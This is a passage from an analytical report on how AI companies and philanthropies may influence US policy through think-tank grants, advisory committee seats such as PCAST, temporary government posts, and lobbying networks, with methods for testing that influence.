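OpenAI's grants to think tanks are the best documented. In April 2026 the company published ideas on economic policy and invited others to test or challenge them, and more than 400 people and organisations responded. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winning projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Centre for European Policy Studies. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that the American recipients came from across the political spectrum.

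OpenAI set the themes of economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI. None of its 14 project summaries mentions licensing AI developers or making them liable for harm, but some of the topics are uncomfortable for the company. The Tax Foundation will assess ways to tax an economy changed by AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology will work out when signs that a system is improving itself out of control should trigger a coordinated response.

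OpenAI's cash averages about $71,000 a project, which is small for think tanks of this size. The Ford Foundation's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research* and the MacArthur Foundation's page of the same title each record a $1 million grant to AEI, approved in May 2025 and in 2026 respectively. Each grant equals the total cash OpenAI is giving to the 14 projects. OpenAI's money is unlikely to change AEI's general outlook, but it can determine what a few researchers study for six months.

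Far more has gone to charities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported grants to 208 organisations for work such as technology training and mental health support for veterans. Recipients can spend the money as they like, but The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported that OpenAI had asked for applications on themes including AI literacy and civic life. The foundation has since committed another $50 million. It is also paying to train local journalists to use AI, with Axios Media among the partners, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

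The utility companies' grants to local charities are a reason to check whether the recipients of these gifts later speak in favor of OpenAI to legislators or regulators, and whether they mention the money when they do. The gifts may turn out to be ordinary philanthropy.

### What think tanks disclose

US law does not require think tanks to name their private donors, so practice varies. The Brookings Institution (2026) publishes a list of donors twice a year and does not allow companies to give anonymously. For July to December 2025, it listed Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as each giving between $500,000 and $999,999. The list does not give the purpose of donations, so a reader of a Brookings paper on AI can learn that Amazon is a large donor but not whether it paid for that paper. Two donors that each gave between $1 million and $2 million are listed only as "Anonymous",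 though Brookings' policy means that neither is a company.

Black's *The Most Important Think Tanks for Tech to Know* describes a wave of newer think tanks that have direct ties to the technology industry through their funding and board members and now steer debates that Brookings and the Heritage Foundation used to lead.

Donors' records fill some of the gaps. A company's foundation has to report its grants on tax forms, and large independent foundations often post theirs online. A direct gift from a company may not be publicly recorded unless the donor or recipient announces it. Outsiders therefore cannot add up what AI companies gave think tanks in 2025 and 2026, and the gifts that companies chose to publicise may not be typical.

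### Philanthropies that fund AI policy

Google once questioned a watchdog group's research on the company because the group was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google. Abdalla and Abdalla remark that Google was accepting that a funder's interests can bias research. Funding from philanthropies that worry about AI can bias research in the same way.

The largest target of such criticism is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away $7 billion since 2011, much of it for global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that it also provided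 the first $2.9 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government.

The best-known accusation came in October 2023, when *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was covertly influencing Washington. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the report, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that its interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would immediately restrain AI companies.

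More recent critics think such funders want too much regulation. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a partisan campaign group, accuses them of running "captive think tanks". Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. The allies' money does not necessarily come from Anthropic, and they may have worried about AI since before the company existed.

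Supporters of the fellowships answered in 2023 that the fellows supplied technical knowledge that Congress lacked, according to Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that predictions colleagues there had made years ago were coming true. On Coefficient Giving's site, Caleb Watney, who co-founded a think tank that it supported early on, argues that AI requires capable institutions, that many of them do not exist yet, and that philanthropy has to help build them.

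These defences are reasonable, but they do not show that the spending left policy advice unchanged. A funder can be right about the risks and still choose which experts Congress hears. Open Philanthropy stated this aim when it gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for AI seminars. It wrote in the grant note, which Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series* reproduces, that the seminars could help "identify and empower influential experts". Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe industry using the same methods, selection and amplification. Open Philanthropy's note also gave the amount, period and purpose of the grant, which is more than Brookings' list reveals about Amazon's gift.

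The interests behind the money may differ, however. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a philanthropy that shifts policy for its own reasons has influence but has not captured policy for an industry. To establish capture, the critics of 2023 would need to show that AI companies were acting through Open Philanthropy and that the resulting policy served them. The policies alone do not settle this, because licensing, for example, would restrain the leading developers but could also keep out smaller rivals.

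It would help to know whom a philanthropy turns down. lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote a forum post correcting misconceptions about its AI grants. Because of what the post left out, a commenter suspected that the main funder might be unwilling to fund right-of-centre policy work. A list of rejected proposals could confirm or refute that.

### Testing whether a grant changed anything

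The dates of a think tank's statements can mislead, because an organisation that hopes for a grant may adjust its work in advance. The Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026), its notice of the OpenAI grant, links to "The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown", an article that its own Michael Mandel published in *The Atlantic* in June. OpenAI, which needs data centres, announced the grant two months later. Mandel most likely held this view already, and there is no evidence that the institute adjusted its work to win the grant. But OpenAI had invited proposals in April, so a fair baseline would use what the institute's staff wrote before then.

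Opinion may also be changing everywhere at once, so researchers need a group that received no money:

estimated effect = (funded, after − funded, before) − (unfunded, after − unfunded, before)

Suppose funded think tanks opposed licensing in 40% of their papers before the grants and 55% afterwards, while similar unfunded ones went from 30% to 43%. The funded group rose by 15 percentage points and the unfunded group by 13, so the estimated effect of the grants is 2 points. As with the lobbyists who lost a senator, this estimate is more believable if the two groups' percentages had moved together for several years before the grants.

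Rejected applicants are probably the best comparison group, since they also wanted the money and had a suitable project. If OpenAI released its reviewers' scores, researchers could compare projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, much as Fowler and colleagues did with close elections. Fourteen winners are too few for a reliable estimate. The OpenAI Foundation's fund for charities had nearly 3,000 applicants, which is enough, but most of them probably say little about AI policy.

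Researchers should measure how much each group publishes separately from what it argues. If a think tank doubles its output after receiving a grant but its conclusions stay the same, the money has helped it publicize views it already held. If it reverses its position, it may have done so in exchange for the money. Researchers could also check the group's work on subjects in which the donor has no stake, where a grant should make no difference.

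Even a good comparison of winners and rejected applicants could miss the funding's effect, because rejected applicants may also soften their criticism of OpenAI in the hope of winning next time. If both groups soften their criticism by similar amounts, the difference between them will be close to zero.

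## Advisory seats and temporary government posts

Executives can advise from within government while keeping their company jobs. Some sit on official advisory committees, and others take temporary posts in the White House. Both arrangements put names on the public record, but this is evidence only that those people had access.

### What the Advisory Committee Act makes public

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after finding that advisory committees had multiplied and that outsiders could not see how they worked. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), the law generally covers any advisory group that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

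| Record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Charter | The committee's mission, duties and expected number of meetings |
| Notice, at least 15 days before a meeting | Time, place and agenda, and whether the public may attend |
| Minutes | Who was present, what they discussed, how they resolved it, and the documents they received or approved |
| Reports, if the committee writes any | A copy goes to the Library of Congress |

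The act also requires "fairly balanced" membership. When a presidential committee makes public recommendations, the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do about them or why he will do nothing, so researchers can compare the advice with the response. But the minutes do not have to record which member argued for what. The GAO also found in 2020 that some committees were not following the rules on minutes.

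The openness rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act don't cover much of the advice that government receives. Committees can close a meeting to protect trade secrets. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee are exempt, and so are sessions in which members only gather facts or draft position papers. These exemptions matter for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the White House's main panel of outside science advisers. Subcommittees do most of its work, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports.

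Chapter 10 of the US Code's title on government organisation exempts a task force made up entirely of federal officials, even if it spends all its time meeting companies. It also exempts a group whose members each give individual advice. A president can therefore invite ten chief executives to dinner and ask each of them about AI regulation without keeping minutes. Telephone calls leave no minutes either. The statute also exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, and lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt that office's own committees on national security grounds.

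### Counting industry's seats

The simplest measure of industry's role in official advice is its share of advisory seats. The table gives this share for three bodies that have advised on AI, with two earlier versions of PCAST for comparison. The PCAST figures exclude the chairs.

| Body | Members | From companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
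| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| PCAST, Trump's first term | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| PCAST under Biden | 28 | At most 9 | At most 32% |
| PCAST, as appointed in March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 92% |

Even this measure involves judgement about whom to count. The six on the National Security Commission include its chair, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the venture capitalist Gilman Louie. Counting only the four serving executives, from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, would reduce the share to 27%.

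Federal News Network's list of the Homeland Security board's members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as those of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Technology companies had only ten of the 22 seats. According to the department's press release, which SecurityInfoWatch carried as *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board's task was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. Companies run much of that infrastructure, so their presence on the board was to be expected.

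The current PCAST is the outlier. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) identified one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, among the 13 members. Eight of the others come from companies that build AI, supply its chips and computing power, or invest in it, and two of those eight are from Oracle. The industry members' seniority is also new. Only two of the seven in Trump's first term were chief executives, and the rest were research heads or chief technology officers. (Taylor's total for that term is 15 people, two more than Scientific American's, but the industry share is almost the same.) Counting seats does not distinguish a company's chief scientist from its owner, though they may give quite different advice.

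The balance could still change. In *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), the White House promised to appoint more members soon, for a total of up to 24. If all 11 remaining seats went to academics, industry's share would fall to 50%. In late October, the White House's official page for the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still referred to Trump's appointment of "the first members".

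The 92% share may be a result of the president's science policy rather than evidence that industry influences it. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told *Nature* that PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. A president who already opposes regulation will choose executives who agree with him, just as donors choose friendly politicians. Companies with advisory seats don't form a single bloc, either. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both sat on the Homeland Security board, though their companies publicly disagree about selling chips to China.

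Advisory board members from outside industry can still come from organizations that industry funds. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings held a non-industry seat on the Homeland Security board, and Brookings lists Amazon and Google.org among its donors. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has paid less attention to such indirect ties than to its scientific advisers' ties.

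A seat count also cannot capture advice that the government has stopped seeking. The government has dismissed hundreds of outside science advisers since Trump returned to office, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

### David Sacks and the special government employee

Advisory committee members usually serve as either representatives or special government employees. Representatives speak for an interest, such as an industry or a trade union. Agencies expect them to be partial, so they do not review them for conflicts of interest. Special government employees are supposed to use their own judgement on the government's behalf. They can work for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay, and may keep outside jobs. They do not have to sit on a committee, and presidents also use the status to bring people into the White House.

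In December 2024, Trump named the venture capitalist David Sacks as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar". Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in both industries, and he took no government salary. Fortune (2024) reported that he did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but had to stay out of matters that could affect them.

A waiver can lift that last restriction. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes one dated 5 March 2025, which let Sacks work on "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In ethics law, this phrase means rules that affect a whole class of companies, rather than a contract or lawsuit involving a specific company. Sacks received a second waiver for AI.

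Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website put his remaining stakes in private digital-asset companies at under 3.8% of his investments. He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR story from Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis behind them.

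*Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (New York Times, 2025) examined Sacks's holdings and reported that the waivers described those he had kept as "not so substantial" as to influence his work. His spokeswoman told the newspaper that the claim of a conflict was false, that he had followed the rules, and that the job had cost him money.

The published figures are not enough to judge the size of the conflict. The 3.8% covers only cryptocurrency, and the 400 is a count of companies, so it could include tiny stakes and ordinary software firms that have added an AI feature. An outsider would need the value of Sacks's stake in each company and an estimate of how much a given policy would change it. For example, a hypothetical investor with $50 million in AI companies would gain $1 million from a policy that raised the value of those companies by 2%.

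Even if Sacks had a large financial interest, that would not prove it changed his advice. In June 2026 he warned that overregulation could cause America to lose its lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). An investor protecting his portfolio might say that, but so might someone who believed it and had no investments. Decisions in which his holdings favored one choice and his stated principles favored another would be more informative.

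The limit on days is equally hard to check. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published a letter asking Sacks how many days he had served and whether he had exceeded his limit of 130. Someone working five days a week would reach that limit in six months. Outsiders can't tell how many days Sacks served unless the White House releases a count.

He resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, and became co-chair of PCAST with Michael Kratsios. He evidently kept his access. He reportedly raised the objections that led Trump to reject the first executive order on frontier models in May, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. A researcher who counted only his days in the temporary post would have missed this later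 access.

### How drug advisers voted

Researchers studying the FDA have done more than count advisory seats. The agency's committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug works well enough to approve, and members report their financial ties to the companies affected. Two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned in 2009, found no statistically significant relationship between ties and votes.

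*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from those who also had ties to its competitors. The probabilities below come from The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014).

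| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | Probability of a vote for the sponsor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | – | 52% | – |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 63% | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times | No detectable difference from members with no ties | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 84% | 0.005 |

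The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. A 52% probability means odds of about 1.08. Multiplying that by 4.97 gives odds of about 5.4, or a probability of 84%.

The result for members with several ties surprised Pham-Kanter, who had expected more ties to mean more bias. She told Relias Media that such people may depend less on any one company, or may be different to begin with, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the ties were not randomly assigned. A company may also invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. Pham-Kanter worried that biased advisers might now collect extra ties to look neutral, which would not benefit the public if the second explanation is right.

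Conflicts of interest can bias individual votes without changing many results. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research that found they had little practical effect on the outcomes of votes. On average, only 13% of members at a meeting had a conflict, and only some of those had exclusive ties. If two members of a twelve-person committee had exclusive ties, raising each one's probability of a favourable vote by 11 percentage points would add about a fifth of a vote on average, which would matter only when the committee was almost evenly split.

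The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' votes either. The researcher Joseph Daval told a conference panel covered by AJMC that, between 2010 and 2021, the agency declined to approve 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote and approved the rest. The share of drugs it sent to a committee also fell, from about half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

### What an AI advisory body would have to record

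Drug approval suits this kind of study because each vote concerns a named product, so it is clear which company wants approval and which companies compete with it. Most advice on AI concerns general policy, where a company's interest is harder to identify. A licensing rule might burden a large developer and also protect it from smaller rivals, so a researcher could not say in advance which vote favoured it. If every developer wanted the same outcome, comparing advisers tied to one developer with advisers tied to several would reveal nothing.

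An AI committee would come closer to the FDA's if it advised on particular models, as it might if Congress required approval before release. For each decision, it would have to keep:

- the exact question, fixed before the discussion;
- each member's vote, by name;
- the companies that stood to gain or lose from each answer;
- each member's ties to those companies, with their type, value and dates;
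- the names of members who withdrew from the vote, and why;
- what the government then decided.

The Advisory Committee Act guarantees only some of this information. Special government employees on a committee must file financial disclosures with their agency, but representatives do not, so an AI committee would need its own disclosure rule for industry representatives.

It would also need many votes, and members without industry ties for comparison. Only one of the current PCAST's 13 members comes from outside industry. If all 13 voted on 20 questions a year, they would take about 60 years to cast as many votes as Pham-Kanter studied. Several expert panels reviewing many models, or many separate findings about each model, would be more useful than one eminent council.

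Researchers would also want to know whether the votes were right, because a member who votes in a company's favor may have read the evidence well. They could check the votes against faults found after a model's release, if the committee had recorded what its members knew when they voted.

Named votes can make committee members less candid. Sean Tunis, a former FDA and Medicare official, told the same conference panel that experts on a Medicare committee would voice doubts about the evidence privately, but almost none would do so publicly. Some people now want FDA committees to discuss without voting, because a vote can limit officials' options. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, argued at an FDA hearing for keeping the votes, partly because so much research on conflicts of interest depends on them. Medicare's solution was to have members rate the strength of the evidence on a scale. Ratings would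 suit an AI committee well, since researchers can compare them as easily as votes and members can express doubt without opposing a model's release outright.

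## Mapping ties between people and organisations

Jobs, grants, advisory seats and lobbying contracts each connect one person or organisation to another. Researchers can combine records of these ties into a network and look for connections that no single record reveals. For example, a company that never contacts a congressional committee may fund a think tank whose former analyst now works for that committee. The network shows routes that influence could take, but researchers need other evidence to establish that a company used one and changed a policy.

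### From records to a network

A network consists of nodes and ties. In a map of AI policy, the nodes would be people, organisations and bills, and the ties would be jobs, grants, advisory seats and lobbying reports that name a bill. Some ties have a direction, since a grant goes from donor to recipient, and some have a weight, such as the size of the grant.

Career records usually connect people to organisations, not organisations to each other. *The Structure of Washington Lobbying Networks* (Baumgartner, La Pira and Thomas, 2008) uses the job histories of 1,717 lobbyists to connect them to the parts of the federal government where they once worked. Researchers can turn such data into a map of organisations alone by counting the people each pair of organisations has in common, which they call projection. The table below does this for three of Trump's technology advisers, with a 1 wherever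 the person has held a post.

| Person | White House | PCAST | Craft Ventures | Scale AI | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Kratsios | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sriram Krishnan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Bₚᵢ is the entry for person p and organisation i, the weight of the tie between organisations i and j is

Wᵢⱼ = Σₚ BₚᵢBₚⱼ

The White House and PCAST have two people in common, so their tie has a weight of 2. The White House has a tie of weight 1 to each of the three companies. Craft Ventures and Scale AI have nobody in common, so they have no tie.

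Even this small map depends on judgement. The White House is a single node, but if the science office that Kratsios heads were a separate node, the tie of weight 2 would become two ties of weight 1. Scale AI, which Kratsios left before he joined the government, has the same kind of tie as Craft Ventures, which remained Sacks's firm while he served.

Projection also loses information. Three companies that sit on one advisory committee form a triangle in the projected network, because each pair shares the committee. They would form the same triangle if each pair instead shared a different lobbyist, even though companies on a committee meet in one room and companies that share lobbyists may never meet.

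Large bodies can dominate a projected map. The Homeland Security AI board had 22 members, and if each came from a different organisation, the board would create 231 ties between organisations. Researchers can divide the weight of each tie by the number of other members, 21 in this case, or skip the projection and keep people and organisations in the same network.

### Degree and betweenness

A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Its betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two other nodes:

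C(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between nodes s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum covers each pair of nodes other than v once. A node with high betweenness looks like a broker, because other nodes must go through it or take a longer route.

Suppose the public record shows five bodies linked in a line: a committee office, a think tank, company A, a White House office and company B. Company A has the highest betweenness because it lies on the only route between four pairs of bodies. The committee office and the think tank are each connected to the White House office and company B only through company A.

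| Body | Degree in the line | Betweenness in the line | Degree in the ring | Betweenness in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee office | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Think tank | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Company A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| White House office | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Company B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose company B's chief executive regularly telephones the committee office, but no record of the calls exists. Adding that tie turns the line into a ring. Each body now lies between only its two neighbours, so all five have a betweenness of 1 and company A no longer stands out. Degree is less sensitive to the missing tie, because adding it raises the degree of only two bodies, by one each.

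Conversely, if the true network is the ring, hiding any one of its five ties leaves a line. The body farthest from the hidden tie is then in the middle and looks like the broker, so hiding a different tie makes a different body look like the broker.

Using betweenness also means assuming that influence takes the shortest route and passes through every kind of tie. Even if company A gave the think tank a grant and a former think tank analyst now works in the committee office, the analyst may not have passed company A's views to the committee.

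### Lobbying networks in Congress

*Measuring the dynamical evolution of the United States lobbying network* (Bacik, Ondras and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest map of federal lobbying, based on LobbyView, a database built from more than 1.6 million lobbying reports filed since 1999. Its network for 2017 has five layers: 10,694 clients, 4,405 lobbying firms and in-house departments, 11,543 lobbyists, 128 government bodies and 374 members of Congress.

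The reports list the ties in the first three layers, but not those between lobbyists and legislators, because the law does not require lobbyists to name the legislators they contact. Bacik and colleagues instead drew a tie wherever a lobbyist had once worked for a legislator. In recent years about 80% of senators and 60% of representatives had at least one former employee working as a lobbyist. These ties show which lobbyists could probably get a legislator to return their call, but they miss every relationship that began some other way.

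In *Mapping Political Communities* (2020), Kim and Kunisky tied an interest group to a legislator if the group reported lobbying on a bill that the legislator had sponsored in the Congress of 2013–2014. Bill numbers start again at 1 in each new Congress, which made it hard to identify the right bill. For example, Google's first report of 2013 listed bills from the Congress that had just ended, so a careless match would have tied the company to the wrong sponsors. To find the right bill, Kim and Kunisky's software compared the words around each number with the text of the possible bills.

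They then looked for communities, meaning sets of groups and legislators that kept appearing on the same bills. A group or legislator could belong to several communities at once. The model predicts the number of interactions between group i and legislator j as

Σ_z κ_z α_iz β_jz

- κ_z is the total activity in community z.
- α_iz is group i's share of that activity on the lobbying side.
- β_jz is legislator j's share on the sponsoring side.

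If a community produced 1,000 interactions, and a group accounted for 2% of the lobbying and a senator for 5% of the sponsoring, the model would predict one interaction between them. The software estimates these shares by finding the values that best fit the observed counts.

Some communities were narrow, following an industry or a committee's jurisdiction, while other groups and legislators had connections across many policy areas. Members of the Senate's commerce and science committee, which handles much technology policy, belonged to an unusually wide range of communities. Kim and Kunisky suggest counting the committee among Congress's "power committees", alongside those that control taxes and spending.

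A legislator's position in such a network can be a result of power as well as a source of it. For example, Harry Reid's activity became concentrated in fewer communities when he lost the post of Senate majority leader, presumably because groups follow the bills of legislators who can get them passed.

Like the filings they come from, these ties do not show which side a group took. Senator John Rockefeller and the cable television industry's trade association had the most bills in common of any pair in the data, with 26. Rockefeller chaired the commerce committee, so the association had to follow his bills whether it supported them or not. In a map of AI policy built this way, a company trying to block Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have the same tie to her as one that had helped to write it.

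In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Jiseon Kim and colleagues (2025) used AI to infer groups' positions on bills from lobbying reports. Researchers could use the published dataset to separate supporters from opponents, though they should check the inferred positions against groups' public statements.

### Does a central position bring influence?

*Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) examines whether well-connected groups get more from Congress, using 6,633 House bills from 1999 to 2010. The sponsors or their allies had promoted each bill in a "Dear Colleague" letter, a message House members send one another to ask for support. Some letters listed the interest groups that endorsed the bill.

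The researchers built the network from a different source, the briefs that outside groups file in Supreme Court cases. Two groups had a tie if they had signed the same brief. The researchers scored each group by eigenvector centrality, which counts a group's ties but gives more weight to ties with well-connected groups. They then gave each bill the score of its best-connected endorser.

A typical bill endorsed only by unconnected groups had a predicted 33 cosponsors. The prediction rose to 38 with an endorsement from a group as well connected as the Anti-Defamation League, and to 51 with one as well connected as Planned Parenthood. To reach 51 cosponsors without such a group, a sponsor would have needed 61 endorsements from groups of average or lower standing.

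The advantage did not clearly last, as having a well-connected endorser had no statistically significant direct effect on whether a committee approved the bill or the House passed it. The number of endorsers and the number of cosponsors both predicted passage, so a well-connected group may still help a bill indirectly by attracting cosponsors. That help would be small, since by the study's estimates, going from 33 to 51 cosponsors would raise a 9% chance of passage to a little under 10%.

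Even the result for cosponsors may not be causal. Sponsors choose which groups to approach, and prominent groups can save their endorsements for bills that already look popular. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues controlled for the sponsor's seniority, party and committee posts and whether the bill was major legislation, but they could not measure everything that makes a bill attractive.

Researchers could repeat the study on AI bills using cosponsors as the outcome, since almost no AI bills pass. The sample would be small, because only 27% of the bills in the original study had letters that named endorsing groups. The same share of the 99 AI bills in the current Congress would be about 27 bills.

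Other studies compare network position with reputation. In *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics*, Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023) collected data from organisations involved in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden. An organisation's ties and official roles were better predictors of which others considered it influential than tactics such as lobbying or media campaigns. Their statistical model accounted for the way one tie makes others more likely, as when two organisations meet through a shared partner.

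But reputation can be a poor guide to results. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy and compared their reputations with how far policy matched their stated preferences. Those with bigger political budgets had stronger reputations for influence, yet policy matched their preferences less well, perhaps because organisations spend more when they face policies they dislike. An organisation can therefore hold a central position and have a strong reputation without getting favourable policy.

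Citations are another way to map ties. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies published between 1998 and 2021. When government documents cited policy work that drew on scientific research, that work came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies. Think tanks that cited more science were also more central in this citation network, even after the researchers accounted for their age, revenue, location, ideology and output.

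Kim and colleagues use centrality in this network to measure influence, but it is closer to a measure of attention, because a committee can cite a report to justify a decision it has already made. This would explain their finding that committees in both chambers cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control. If the pattern holds, different think tanks will move to the centre of AI policy after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, even if none of them has become more persuasive.

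### Maps of technology lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, produced the best-known map of technology lobbying in Brussels. *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (Social Europe, 2021) described it as the first to chart the industry's "lobby network" and put the industry's spending at nearly €100 million a year. By October 2025, the two groups' figure was €151 million, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). They also estimated that the industry had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023 (Digital Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*).

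The Dutch research group SOMO argues in *Innovation or irrelevance* that large technology companies fund a huge number of trade associations, consultancies and think tanks, which repeat the companies' arguments and make support for them look broader than it is. SOMO cites a leaked Google memo with a proposal to "reset the political narrative" with help from academics, think tanks and transatlantic allies.

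The memo is better evidence of intent than any map, but it does not show that Google's money changed what the allies argued. Researchers could use the meeting records that EU officials publish to test whether the network works as SOMO describes. If companies coordinate the groups they fund, those groups should meet the same officials in the same weeks more often than unfunded groups that work on the same laws and have as many meetings overall.

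Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) describes a new power centre in Washington, made up of very wealthy companies, lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars. The closest precedent for a formal analysis of technology lobbying is an older study by Bacik and colleagues of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill introduced in October 2011 that internet companies helped to defeat.

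Bacik and colleagues looked at the 67 publicly traded US companies that lobbied on the bill in the last quarter of that year. More than 40% of these companies were in the information sector, compared with only about 10% of lobbying clients in general. The information companies were more likely than the others to hire several outside firms, to contact the president's staff, and to use lobbyists who had worked for current legislators of both parties. The researchers take this as support for the idea that a varied lobbying campaign helps a company win.

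One bill is weak evidence for that, especially since the companies had also stirred up a public backlash. The "Information" sector code also groups software and internet companies with publishers, broadcasters and film studios, and the entertainment and media companies broadly supported the bill. Some of the broad campaigning that Bacik and colleagues found may therefore have come from the bill's supporters, who lost. A map of AI lobbying on chip exports would have the same flaw if it put Nvidia and Anthropic in one "AI industry" category.

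Most of the records needed to map the AI policy network in Washington already exist in lobbying filings, career data and foundations' tax forms. Nobody appears to have combined them and tested the result.

### Checks for a map of AI policy

The rule for who is included in a map can determine who looks important. A researcher who starts with OpenAI and follows its ties outwards will find OpenAI near the centre. It would be safer to include every organisation that reported lobbying on any of the 99 AI bills, or that answered a particular federal request for comment, and to publish the rule.

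Kim and Kunisky published their filtering rules. They removed groups with fewer than 30 ties and legislators with fewer than five, and repeated both steps until no more dropped out, because each removal reduces the number of ties others have. This left 676 groups and 523 legislators. The share of possible group-legislator pairs with a bill in common rose from about 2% to almost 10%. The method needs active participants to give clear results, but a reader who saw only the filtered network would think Congress and the lobbying industry were far more closely connected than they are.

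A network can also seem to change because its data source has grown. Kim and colleagues found growing ideological division among think tanks, but the database they used kept adding organisations, which might have created the trend. When they excluded all citations involving newly added organisations, the trend was nearly identical.

The map should also record when each tie began and ended. According to Bacik and colleagues, up to a third of the relationships between clients and lobbying firms change each year, so a map that combines five years of data will contain chains of ties that never all existed at the same time. Dates also rule out some explanations. If an analyst left a think tank in 2023 and a company first funded the think tank in 2025, the grant cannot have shaped what the analyst wrote there.

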